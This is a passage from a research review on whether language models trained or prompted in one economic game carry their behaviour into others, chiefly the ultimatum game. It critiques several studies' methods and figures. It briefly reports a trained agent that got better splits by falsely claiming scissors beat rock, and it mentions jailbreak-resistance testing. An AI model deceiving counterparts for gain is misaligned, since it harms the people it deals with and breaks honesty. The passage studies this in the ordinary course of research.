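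Na and colleagues also used profiles from one kind of game to simulate another, which is the closest they came to testing strategic generalisation. The best single features from public-goods games and from bargaining both improved the simulation of money requests. Neither public-goods games nor money-request games supplied a feature that clearly improved the simulation of bargaining. The feature from the money-request games lowered the public-goods score from −1.0 to −68.0.

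They suggest that a single request reveals too little about a person, whereas a record of repeated play shows habits that carry over to other games. The feature may also transfer badly because it describes how closely a player follows the payoffs, and in a public-goods game the payoffs often reward keeping one's money while others contribute. A description accurate in one game could therefore make simulated players far too selfish in another. Fitting such a profile to dictator games and using it to predict offers and rejections in the ultimatum game would carry a similar risk. The profile would describe how much people give when nobody can refuse, which may leave out what they expect a responder to reject.

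## Training models on values and preferences, then testing them on other games

Post-training, unlike fitting prompts to people's play, changes the model itself. Some researchers have used it to teach a model a moral rule or a preference in one game, then tested the model on others. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o only on a version of the prisoner's dilemma and then had it play both roles of the ultimatum game.

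### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that are rewarded. The usual reward in a game is the player's own payoff, but they also wrote rewards that express moral views.

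The deontological reward reflects the idea that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. It penalises the model for betraying an opponent who has just cooperated:

reward = −ξ if the model defects after the opponent cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise,

where ξ is a positive number. The utilitarian reward counts both players' payoffs equally:

reward = own payoff + opponent's payoff

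Neither reward determines exactly what the model learns. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. If the opponent cooperates, cooperating produces a total of 6 and defecting produces 4. If the opponent defects, the totals are 4 and 2. Cooperating always produces a total 2 higher than defecting, so a model that has learned "always cooperate" earns as much utilitarian reward as one that adds up the payoffs. "Always cooperate" also earns the full deontological reward, and so does copying the opponent's last move.

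Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four unseen matrix games, in which two players each choose one of two actions at the same time. Some of the moral strategies carried over. But the utilitarian model kept cooperating even where defecting would have raised the joint payoff, so it had probably learned to cooperate rather than to maximise that payoff.

The new games also used new labels for the actions, so the models could not just repeat the words they had learned. Separately, Tennant and colleagues kept the trained labels but swapped their meanings, and the models' behaviour changed. A model that had learned only to cooperate would have switched labels and kept cooperating, so training had taught the models something about particular words as well as about the actions.

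None of these games was the ultimatum game, and even if the values taught by either reward transferred perfectly, they would determine little about how to play it. A utilitarian responder accepts $1 out of $10, because accepting gives the two players $10 in total and rejecting gives them nothing. A utilitarian proposer cares only that the offer is accepted, so all splits the responder is sure to accept are equally good. The deontological rule covers replies to cooperation, but the proposer moves first and has nothing to reply to. For the responder, the rule would forbid rejecting a kind offer, if rejection counts as defection, but it does not cover stingy offers.

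### Were the new games new enough?

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) object that Tennant and colleagues used many training steps and tested on scenarios similar to the training ones, which makes generalisation hard to prove. The objection is fair because the models still chose between two actions in a small table of payoffs, even though the payoffs and labels were new. The utilitarian model's cooperation in the wrong game also shows that a simple habit can look like a moral principle in games that resemble the training game.

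An and Du instead trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, using a dataset of 680 written moral dilemmas with two possible actions each. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma under three ethical theories and chose an action under each one. The training rewarded both the choice and the reasoning. On unseen dilemmas, the score for agreement with utilitarianism rose by 0.757, and the score for deontology rose by 0.450 after training on that theory.

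These gains are hard to translate into changed decisions. The score starts from roughly the share of dilemmas in which the model picks the action that a theory recommends, then compares the theories with each other:

score for a theory = exp(its share / τ) ÷ the sum of exp(share / τ) over all three theories

A smaller τ makes the formula exaggerate differences more. If the shares are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, the first theory scores 0.38 when τ is 1 but 0.79 when τ is 0.1. The test dilemmas came from the same collection as the training dilemmas, so An and Du's own test is open to much the same objection as the test they criticise. Their test also contained no bargaining game.

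*Pedagogical Games* (2026) tests transfer to settings less like the training material. It reports that a model trained only on numerical games without moral language took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments unrelated in meaning to those games. Training on repeated public-goods games had this effect, but training on two-player reciprocity games did not. The effect also required a training environment whose complexity suited the model's ability.

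This comes closest to answering An and Du's objection, since the test environments no longer resemble the training games. The 35% is a maximum, though, so it doesn't show the typical effect. The two kinds of training may differ in their effects because a model in a two-player game can earn its reward by learning how to respond to its opponent's last move, which may not help where nobody makes such a move. A player who pays into a shared fund has no single opponent to respond to, so that training may favour a broader concern for others. This explanation is a guess, and the larger groups in the shared-fund games could also have had an effect.

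For the ultimatum game, the finding suggests that a developer should try public-goods training before training on the prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't predict how much a model will offer, because a model can refrain from harming anyone and still keep $9 out of $10.

### From copied choices to a utility function

A developer can also train a model on worked answers instead of rewards. In 2024, researchers trained a smaller Llama 2 model to reproduce a larger model's choices in social dilemmas, a method called distillation. This is an easy way to pass on behaviour, but the smaller model learns to copy whatever the larger one happened to do, so if those choices followed no consistent preference, it can't learn one from them.

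Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, a study first circulated in 2025, instead calculated the training answers from a formula. They trained two versions of GPT-4o. One should maximise its own expected payoff, given its beliefs about what other players do. The other should have a Kantian preference, which also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way:

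utility = (1 − κ) × own expected payoff against typical players + κ × own expected payoff against a player with the same strategy

The parameter κ is the weight on the moral part. A player with κ = 0 is selfish. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5 for the Kantian agent. Unlike models of inequality aversion, this formula has no penalty for unequal payoffs.

For training, Lu and colleagues used a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each player is equally likely to have either role, so a strategy consists of a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. For both agents, they assumed that other players behave like people in an earlier experiment, in which 33% cooperated when moving first, 28% in reply to cooperation and 11% in reply to defection.

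One of their examples pays each player 81 for mutual cooperation and 38 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. For a selfish first mover, the expected payoffs are

cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16
defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

The selfish agent therefore cooperates as first mover. As second mover it always defects, because defecting earns it 90 rather than 81 if the first mover cooperated, and 38 rather than 34 if the first mover defected. The Kantian agent cooperates as second mover if the first mover cooperated. This lowers its own expected payoff, averaged over both roles, from 51.2 to 49.7, but raises what it would earn against a copy of itself from 62 to 81, so its utility rises from 56.6 to 65.3.

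Each agent learned from 400 such examples, each with different payoffs and a step-by-step calculation. Lu and colleagues selected 320 of them because an altruistic or inequality-averse player would have answered differently. In their introduction, they describe the training data as derived from economic games, in the plural, but according to their methods section every example was a sequential prisoner's dilemma. The ultimatum game was therefore not part of this training, though it may have been part of OpenAI's earlier training of GPT-4o.

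### The held-out ultimatum game

Lu and colleagues used a simplified ultimatum game in which the proposer chooses between an equal split of 100 points and one fixed unequal split. Across six variants, the unequal split gives the responder between 15 and 40 points. A rejection leaves both players with 10 points instead of nothing. The researchers ran each variant 50 times with each agent and compared the answers with those of 112 people in the earlier experiment.

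Both utility functions make clear predictions. Accepting 15 is better than getting 10, so a selfish responder accepts everything. A selfish proposer should choose the unequal split whenever

a × T + (1 − a) × 10 > 50, that is, when a > 40/(T − 10),

where T is what the proposer keeps and a is the chance of acceptance. The required chance runs from 80% when the proposer keeps 60 points to 53% when the proposer keeps 85. People accepted often enough in all six variants. In the most unequal one, where 81% of them accepted, the unequal offer would earn 70.8 points on average.

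The Kantian prediction is the same. Lu and colleagues expect a Kantian proposer to make the unequal offer and a Kantian responder to accept any offer. Two copies of a player who are equally likely to have either role average 50 points whether they split equally or unequally, as long as they accept. The moral half of the formula therefore gives both splits the same value, so the selfish half determines the choice.

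Neither agent played that way. The table shows how often each accepted the unequal offer, with the share of equal proposals in the last row.

| Points offered to the responder | People | GPT-4o before training | GPT-4o told to be selfish | Trained selfish agent | GPT-4o told to be Kantian | Trained Kantian agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 35 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 72% |
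| 30 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 88% | 66% |
| 25 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 24% | 20% | 60% |
| 20 | 88% | 96% | 100% | 14% | 4% | 26% |
| 15 | 81% | 54% | 74% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Average acceptance | 91% | 92% | 95% | 56% | 52% | 49% |
| Equal split proposed | 51% | 96% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The proposals are almost useless for measuring the training's effect, because GPT-4o already chose the equal split 96% of the time. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* lists ultimatum games among the tools for measuring distributive fairness, but an evaluator who looked only at proposals in this version would give a perfect score to an agent trained to be selfish.

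As responder, the selfish agent moved away from selfishness. Its average acceptance rate fell by 36 percentage points, and in 76% of runs it rejected 25 points and got 10 instead. Lu and colleagues call its overall acceptance rate high and consistent with its beliefs, but a belief about other players can't justify that choice for a selfish agent.

Someone who saw only these responses would probably conclude that the agent was averse to inequality. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, accepting 30 out of 100 is worth 30 − 40α and rejecting is worth 10, so a responder accepts if α is at most 0.5. Accepting 25 is worth 25 − 50α, which is below 10 if α is above 0.3. An α between 0.3 and 0.5 therefore reproduces the selfish agent's usual responses in all six variants, even though Lu and colleagues chose most of the training examples to rule out inequality aversion.

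### Beliefs or labels

The equal proposals fit the agents' stated beliefs. The selfish agent expected only 31 to 50% of responders to accept the unequal offer, depending on the variant, which was always too few to make it worthwhile. The same holds for the Kantian agent. Both underestimated how often people accept the unequal offer, but given their beliefs, an equal split was the best reply under either utility function.

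This explanation fails for a second Kantian agent, which was trained without cues about identity. Lu and colleagues point out that it proposed the equal split every time, even though it predicted that between 71 and 86% of responders would accept the unequal offer, enough to favour that offer in every variant.

A simpler explanation is the way the choices were labelled. In the training prompts, the first mover cooperates by choosing LEFT, which is written as 1 in the answer. In the ultimatum game, LEFT is the equal split and is also written as 1. The selfish agent chose 1 as first mover in every run of all three games in the study. It did so even in the sequential prisoner's dilemma, where defecting first is the better choice in five of the six variants under the training formula and the beliefs used in training. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too many examples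 in which cooperating first was the right answer.

The rejections may have a similar cause. After RIGHT, the second player in the training game chooses NORTH to cooperate or EAST to defect. Defecting always earns a selfish player more, so EAST was the correct answer in all 400 of the selfish agent's examples. In the ultimatum game, NORTH accepts an unequal offer and EAST rejects it. The agent accepted nearly every offer of 30 or more, so it wasn't simply repeating EAST, but its training could have led it to choose EAST when accepting gained it only 5 to 15 points.

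Swapping the labels would test this explanation, and Tennant and colleagues' results with swapped labels give reason to expect an effect. Lu and colleagues did not try it, so we can't yet tell from the ultimatum results whether a strategy transferred or only an answer pattern.

### Comparing the agents with controls

When Lu and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to act as a purely self-interested participant in the ultimatum game, it accepted 95% of unequal offers and made some unequal offers. They conclude that prompting failed to produce stable, incentive-sensitive play across the games. That is reasonable for the prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-4o kept returning cooperation despite the instruction, but in the ultimatum game the instruction came closer to producing selfish play than training on 400 examples did. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini fitted the selfish prediction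 better still, given only the standard advice to maximise points. They accepted every unequal offer and proposed an equal split in only 1 to 2% of runs.

The Kantian instruction and the Kantian training had similar effects on average, with acceptance rates of 52% for the instruction and 49% for the training. Both made GPT-4o reject low offers, even though the Kantian formula advises accepting them. The word "moral" or the mention of good outcomes may simply bring up the familiar idea that people should refuse unfair offers.

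Lu and colleagues did not train a control agent on neutral material, but comparing the two trained agents partly makes up for this, because both were trained on the same number of examples of the same game. Their average acceptance rates differ by only 7 percentage points, and both are around 40 points below GPT-4o's. Most of the fall in the average therefore has little to do with whether the training was selfish or Kantian. The preference did affect how acceptance varied with the offer, since the selfish agent's acceptance rate changed abruptly between offers of 30 and 25 and the Kantian agent's did not.

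When the identity cues were left out of training, the Kantian agent accepted 86% of unequal offers instead of 49%, and 78% of 15-point offers instead of 2%. For responders in the ultimatum game, the cues therefore had about as large an effect as the training itself, although Lu and colleagues conclude that the cues had a limited effect on behaviour.

Results are more encouraging in the other held-out game, the trust game. A first player can invest by passing points to a second player, who receives an increased amount and either returns some of it or, if selfish, keeps it all. Before training, GPT-4o returned points 95% of the time. The Kantian agent returned them 88% of the time and the selfish agent 55%, or 9% without the identity cues. These differences are in the direction the utility functions predict, but keeping the points is again labelled EAST. The printed prompt also contradicts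 itself. It first states that LEFT leaves the second player no choice, then lists payoffs under which RIGHT does.

Lu and colleagues also fitted a single utility function to each agent's answers in all three games. The estimated Kantian weight rose from 0.05 for GPT-4o to 0.41 for the Kantian agent, close to the intended 0.5. It also rose to 0.17 for the selfish agent, whose intended weight was zero. These estimates combine answers from the training game, the prisoner's dilemma, with answers from the held-out games, so a good fit could come mostly from the training game.

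### Prices and moral dilemmas

Lu and colleagues next had the agents set prices in a market with two sellers, a task that was also absent from the training examples. Each unit costs 1 to produce. If both sellers maximise profit separately in a single round, the price is 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both would charge 1.93. Pairs of identical agents played three runs of 300 rounds under each of two prompts. Both prompts asked for long-run profit, and one also encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds.

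| Prompt | GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Kantian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Exploration and undercutting | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

Training lowered prices under both prompts, and the Kantian agent charged the least. Lu and colleagues regard its low price under the competitive prompt as consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt, but the utility function they trained it on gives a reason to charge more. The function counts only the sellers' payoffs, not any benefit to customers, and if the other seller copied the agent's price, both would earn the most at the monopoly price. With this demand curve, two sellers with κ = 0.5 would settle on about 1.71 in a single round, well above both the competitive price and the Kantian agent's 1.44.

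The order of the agents is also uncertain, because each condition had only three runs. Each average covers 60 prices, but these come from successive rounds of the same runs, so they are far from independent. A Kantian agent facing a selfish one charged slightly more than its rival under both prompts.

In the moral dilemmas, an autonomous car must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve and kill its passengers. Lu and colleagues asked each agent the questions 200 times. In the first set, GPT-4o and both trained agents always called swerving the moral choice, so the answers couldn't show any effect of training. In the second set, Lu and colleagues asked each agent to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to buy a car programmed to save the most lives.

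| Passenger travelling with the buyer | GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Kantian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family member | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Coworker | 71 | 88 | 67 |

The selfish agent's answers changed a lot, and they look more like concern for family than selfishness. Lu and colleagues interpret the change as self-interest responding to personal stakes. But the buyer dies if the car swerves, whoever else is on board, so an agent that cared only about itself should reject the car every time. It should also want a car that always protects its passengers, yet the selfish agent's average interest in buying one was 0 with a family member on board and 1 with a coworker. The Kantian agent's answers were steady, as its training would predict, but GPT-4o's were nearly as steady without that training.

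The training also affected behaviour that has no obvious connection to either preference. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, a fine-tuned agent scored 0.84 and GPT-4o scored 0.22. Lu and colleagues present this as a benefit of training on economic preferences. But a prisoner's dilemma contains no information about how to recognise a harmful request, so the training examples may have changed how the model answers prompts in general.

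## Training models to win or to reason, then testing them on other games

Developers can reward a model for results that a program can check, such as the right answer to an economics question, a strategy close to equilibrium or the money earned in a negotiation, instead of teaching it a preference. This may teach the model strategic skills that also help in other games. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested trained models on new problems, larger games or new opponents. None of those discussed here reports results for the ultimatum game, and we know of no other study that trained a model for payoff or reasoning and then tested it on a held-out ultimatum game, although one may exist. We can still work out what such training should do to offers and rejections, and check how far the skills carried over in the games that researchers did test.

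### Why equilibrium play can lose money

Suppose a developer trains a model on questions about sequential games and rewards the answers that backward reasoning gives. If the training transferred perfectly to the ultimatum game, the model would offer very little as proposer and accept any offer as responder.

At the illustrative acceptance rates used earlier, an offer of 10 out of 100 earns the proposer less than a third as much as an offer of 40. A model that offered 10 to such responders would have reasoned correctly from a false belief about them. That belief comes from training, where the "right" answer to each question assumes that every player wants only money.

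A model that earns its reward by playing against opponents learns to make higher offers if they refuse low ones. But if they accept anything, it learns to offer almost nothing, like the model trained on the answer key. A researcher who tests either model should therefore also ask it to estimate how likely the responder is to accept each offer.

A responder who accepts any offer loses no money in a single game, but in repeated dealings this gives the proposer no reason to make a good offer.

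There is weak evidence that models with reasoning training play closer to equilibrium. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with GPT-4o in six games. o1 gave less in the dictator game and punished less in the ultimatum game, but the ultimatum difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.083). The two models may also differ in many ways besides their reasoning training.

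### Recon and its economics questions

In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Recon on economics problems to see whether it would also play games better. They started with a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which could already reason step by step. They collected 2,100 problems in 15 categories, using 1,800 for training and 300 for testing. The training problems included 250 on backward reasoning and 500 on how players can enforce cooperation in repeated games. Others covered auctions, voting and common biases in human decisions.

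Recon first learned to imitate 868 correct worked solutions from a larger model. It then went through reinforcement learning, which gave 5 points for an exactly correct answer, deducted 3 for a wrong one, and deducted more for answers in the wrong format. Accuracy on the 300 test problems rose from 48.3% to 59.7% after imitation. Zhou and colleagues report 63.0% after reinforcement learning, but their count of 186 correct answers gives 62%.

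They then had Recon play ten games against itself, 20 times each, and measured how often the two copies reached a Nash equilibrium.

| Type of game | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five games with simultaneous moves | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Five games with sequential moves | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

If the trials are independent, the 95% interval for the total gain runs from about 2 to 22 percentage points in the simultaneous games and from −2 to 16 in the sequential ones. The sequential result, which matters more for the ultimatum game, could therefore be due to chance. The gains were also uneven. One game, Wait-Go, accounted for two thirds of the improvement in the simultaneous group, and in one sequential game equilibrium play fell from 0.65 to 0.50.

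This measure would need changing for the ultimatum game, where any accepted split can result from a Nash equilibrium. Two copies would score 1.00 whether they always agreed on an equal split or always agreed on $1 out of $10. To detect equilibrium reasoning, a researcher would have to record which offers the responder would accept and count only subgame-perfect play.

Zhou and colleagues also had Recon play ten other games against GPT-4o mini, ten times each. In one of them, a negotiation, the model won 7 times out of 10 before training and 9 afterwards. They count this among the largest gains and conclude that the economic reasoning Recon learned carries over to more general strategic behaviour.

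Ten games per model are far too few for that conclusion. The two models won 16 of their 20 games in total. If training made no difference and those wins fell at random across the 20 games, the trained model would win at least nine of its ten 29% of the time. A 95% interval for the change in its win rate runs from a fall of about 16 percentage points to a rise of about 51. Reliably detecting a true rise from 70% to 90% would take around 60 games with each model.

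The average over all ten games is also inconclusive. It rose from 0.49 to 0.56, but the interval for the change runs from roughly −4 to 18 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues argue that the model can't have relied on memorised patterns, because its score did not change in nim, a game with a known formula for winning. But the model won none of its nim games before or after training, so that result can't show how it improved in other games.

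Recon therefore offers some evidence that training on written problems transfers to simultaneous games, but little evidence that it transfers to bargaining. The comparison had no control model trained on the same amount of non-economic material, so even the gain in simultaneous games might come from extra practice at reasoning in general. Zhou and colleagues would like to include bargaining in future training.

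### From small matrix games to larger ones

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses contamination by generating payoff tables at random. In each game, two players choose an action at the same time, and one player's gain is the other's loss. The model must state how often each player should choose each action. Qwen3.5-9B did perfectly on famous games presented by name, but before training it solved only 34% of random games with two actions per player (2×2), 18% of 3×3 games and 2% of 5×5 games.

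They scored answers by exploitability, which is how much the players could gain in total by switching to their best replies:

exploitability = (row player's best payoff − row player's payoff) + (column player's best payoff − column player's payoff)

Here "best payoff" means the most a player could earn while the other player keeps to the stated strategy. Exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Nie and colleagues divided it by twice the range of payoffs and counted a result below 0.10 as a success.

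In one simple game, each player shows one side of a coin. The row player wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. If the column player shows heads half the time and the row player shows heads 60% of the time, the column player could win 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average by always showing tails. The row player can't gain by switching, so exploitability is 0.2. The payoffs range from −1 to 1, so the score is 0.2/4 = 0.05, which counts as a success. If the row player always showed heads, the score would be 0.25, which counts as a failure.

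The researchers trained the model only on 2×2 and 3×3 games, with new payoffs at every step. One version learned from solutions calculated by a standard algorithm. Another was trained without solutions and received a higher reward for lower exploitability. The table compares these versions with a simple rule in which each player picks the single action whose worst outcome is least bad.

| Game size | Before training, best of 4 answers | Trained on solutions, best of 4 | Trained on solutions, first answer | Trained on rewards, best of 4 | Simple rule |
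|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 18% | 97% | 84% | 66% | 74% |
| 5×5 | 2% | 61% | 33% | 37% | 28% |
| 7×7 | 0% | 32% | 12% | 18% | 10% |

The model's success rate on 5×5 games, a size it had never trained on, rose from 2% to 61%, but this measure counts a game as solved if any of four answers succeeds. A player can submit only one answer, and the model's first answer succeeded on 33% of 5×5 games, compared with 28% for the simple rule. That gap is small next to the standard error, which is up to 7 percentage points for 50 test games. On 7×7 games, the first answer and the rule did almost equally well.

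Nie and colleagues hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 tables by adding actions that a player could rule out step by step. The version trained on solutions solved 95% of these, but only 7% of 12×12 games in which all the actions mattered, so the larger tables alone do not explain the fall in performance. The training seems to have taught a method that works when the problem reduces to a small one.

The ultimatum game poses a further difficulty. The responder can refuse the equilibrium offer, so it guarantees the proposer nothing, whereas in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does. Even a model that could calculate every equilibrium would still have to learn that some opponents don't play equilibrium strategies.

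### New opponents in the same bargaining game

Models can learn how opponents respond by bargaining with them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy products from another copy of the same model. The buyer had a secret budget and the seller had a secret cost. A completed deal earned the buyer

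reward = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|.

When the buyer's budget is above the seller's cost, the buyer earns 1 for buying at that cost and 0 for spending the whole budget. It also earns 0 for ending without a deal, and −1 for offering more than its budget.

The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, and for a while sellers often walked away. It then raised its opening offers and reached more deals. Later it lowered its opening offers again but still closed about 90% of possible deals, which Liu and colleagues attribute to better persuasion. The failed deals gave the model experience of opponents who refuse, which equilibrium questions leave out.

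They trained the buyer on 802 products and tested it on 128 others, then changed the seller. The table gives average rewards. The last three rows are for sellers prompted to beg, insult the buyer or refuse nearly every offer.

| Seller in the test | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seller, new products | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.27 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
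| Begging | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | −0.16 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Unyielding | −0.37 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

One of the figures for the GPT-5.4 seller is probably wrong. Liu and colleagues report that the trained buyer reached a deal 75% of the time and kept 0.408 of the bargaining range in those deals. That would give an average reward of at most 0.31, but they also report an average reward of 0.408. Either figure is well above the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 earned as buyer.

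This is good evidence of transfer to new opponents, although the trained buyer's advantage over the untrained one was smaller against an unyielding seller than against the others. It is not evidence of transfer to a new game, because the tests changed the numbers, the products and the opponent, but the model was always the buyer in a price negotiation with the same rules.

Gains were much smaller in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, where Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four Gemma 4 models as sellers negotiating contracts with 7 to 10 terms. Buyer and seller could sometimes both gain by trading one term for another. The models trained against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini as buyers and were tested against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. With the same learning rate for every model, the average gain ranged from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest, on a scale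 from −0.3 to 1.

Raising the learning rate helped the smaller models, but in one case the benefit depended heavily on the opponent. At ten times the original rate, the smallest model gained 0.050 on average, mostly against Terra, which comes from the same developer as the training buyers. It scored 0.175 higher against Terra than against Claude, compared with a gap of 0.032 to 0.079 for other versions of the same model. Testing against Terra alone would have overstated how well the training generalised.

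Tabacof and Joglekar also left used-car sales out of training to test the sellers on a new kind of product. Only two of the eight gains they measured on car sales had intervals that excluded zero. With 128 car negotiations per model, they might have missed modest gains. Even clear gains would have shown transfer to new wording rather than to a new game, because the car sales used the same bargaining structure.

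Different training methods also improve different aspects of bargaining. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller Qwen3 models to play both buyer and seller. Imitating DeepSeek-R1's negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gains from trade but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then recovered some of the lost deals but reduced the models' share somewhat. After imitation, their share varied less between cheap and expensive items, and this carried over to opponents they had not met in training.

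A skilled bargainer may be a poor proposer in the ultimatum game. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the trained buyer had a budget of $56, opened at $10 and eventually paid $30. In a tournament of released models run by Bergemann and colleagues, the best seller, OpenAI's o3, opened at about three times its cost and then conceded faster than the other sellers. Both strategies rely on being able to make a second offer. If either model opened the same way in the ultimatum game, a refusal would end the game.

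Judging by their rewards, these models should have a minimum acceptable offer close to zero as responders, as equilibrium-trained models should. Tabacof and Joglekar set the reward for ending without a deal at −0.3, below the value of the worst possible contract, so their sellers should accept any final offer. The buyers trained by Liu and colleagues should also accept any final price below their budget.

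### Training for payoff without becoming greedy

When every player trains only for its own payoff, cooperation can collapse. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had copies of a model play each other and rewarded each copy for what it earned. The three repeated games were the prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B, and two games about dividing items that the players valued differently. Models from several developers all ended up playing greedily, even those that had cooperated quite often at the start of training.

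Piche and colleagues then adapted Advantage Alignment, a method originally designed for small neural networks. The advantage of a move is how much better it leaves a player than that player could expect on average beforehand. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a model's actions more likely when its own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a second term. Without the discounting that gives recent rounds more influence, the formula is

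weight on an action = own advantage + β × (sum of own past advantages) × (opponent's advantage)

where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the new term. If the game has gone well for the model so far, training favours actions that help the opponent. If it has gone badly, training favours actions that hurt the opponent. The model can learn reciprocity in this way without a reward for fairness.

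The table gives average payoffs per round in the two division games. "Cooperative" agents keep cooperating even when the other player doesn't.

| Players | Division without messages | Division with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Cooperative agent against greedy agent | 68.3 against 141.7 | 17.5 against 50.6 |
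| Advantage Alignment agent against greedy agent | 82.0 against 86.5 | 26.2 against 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and lost only a little to greedy opponents. In the game without messages, they earned 134 against an unconditional cooperator's 102.7, so they were not simply cooperating with everyone.

Piche and colleagues also ran a harder test, training new agents to earn as much as possible against a fixed opponent. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to a low level of reasoning, the new agent learned to take most of the gains. In the game with messages, a hand of rock, paper or scissors determines which player values the items more, and the new agent sometimes got a better split by claiming that scissors beat rock. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agents learned that they earned the most by cooperating.

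The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train a model from a different family, Olmo 3, broke down. Piche and colleagues tested resistance to exploitation in the games they trained on, so the results again concern new opponents rather than new games.

The formula does make an interesting prediction about the ultimatum game, which was not one of the training games. Suppose a responder expects to earn 4 out of 10 on average, receives an offer of 2 and currently accepts such offers half the time. The responder now expects to earn 1, so the offer has an advantage of −3 for the responder. Accepting would earn the responder 2, or 1 more than expected. It would earn the proposer 8, or 4 more than the proposer can expect at that point. The weight on accepting is therefore

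1 + β × (−3) × 4 = 1 − 12β.

If β is above 1/12, the weight is negative, and training makes the responder more likely to refuse. Ordinary payoff training leaves out the second term, so the weight is 1 and the responder becomes more likely to accept. The proposer moves first and has no past advantages, so its extra term is zero. But if it trained with responders who had learned to refuse low offers, it would have a selfish reason to offer more. So Advantage Alignment might produce something close to human play from players who care only about their own payoffs.

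### When lessons from one game hurt another

Behaviour that carries over can also make a model worse off. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four models play a series of games, ending with a ten-round public-goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record of play and wrote strategic lessons, which the researchers added to the next stage's prompts instead of retraining the models.

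The full series began with two short versions of the prisoner's dilemma, followed by a three-round public-goods game. The table shows average payoffs in the final game. Each of the first four conditions had about 30 groups.

| Preparation | Average payoff | Change from no preparation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211.7 | |
| Short public-goods game only | 199.0 | −6.0% |
| Full series in random order | 182.0 | −14.0% |
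| Full series in order | 153.6 | −27.4% |
| Full series with neutral advice | 251.1 | +18.6% |

The 27.4% loss is too large to be chance, given how much payoffs varied within each condition, but the 6.0% loss could be. The exact size of the larger loss is less certain, because in another of their experiments the average payoff was 184.4 in what appears to be the same final game with no preparation. Against that baseline, the loss is about 17%.

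The damage came from the strategic lessons rather than the earlier games. When neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully" replaced the lessons and the games stayed the same, payoffs were higher than with no preparation at all. Madmoun and Lahlou found what they call learned pessimism in 62% of the written reasoning they coded after the full series, compared with less than 5% after neutral advice. One model defected in the first round because the lessons had led it to predict that everyone else would.

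It is less clear how these lessons lowered payoffs, since the cooperation rate was 0.0% with both the strategic lessons and the neutral advice. Contributions too small to count as cooperation, or money spent on punishment, might explain the difference. Madmoun and Lahlou point out that their series started with games in which defecting is the equilibrium. They did not try starting with games that reward coordination, or changing the models' parameters instead of their prompts.

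In the ultimatum game, pessimism about other players could lower or raise offers. A proposer who has learned that others care only about money will offer less, while one who has learned that they are quick to punish will offer more.

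## Whether internal features found in one game change play in another

The experiments so far measure only a model's answers. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also record its activations (the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a prompt) and can change them while it plays, which is called activation steering. If a change derived from one game also alters play in the ultimatum game, the model probably relies on some of the same internal computations in both.

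### How to steer a model

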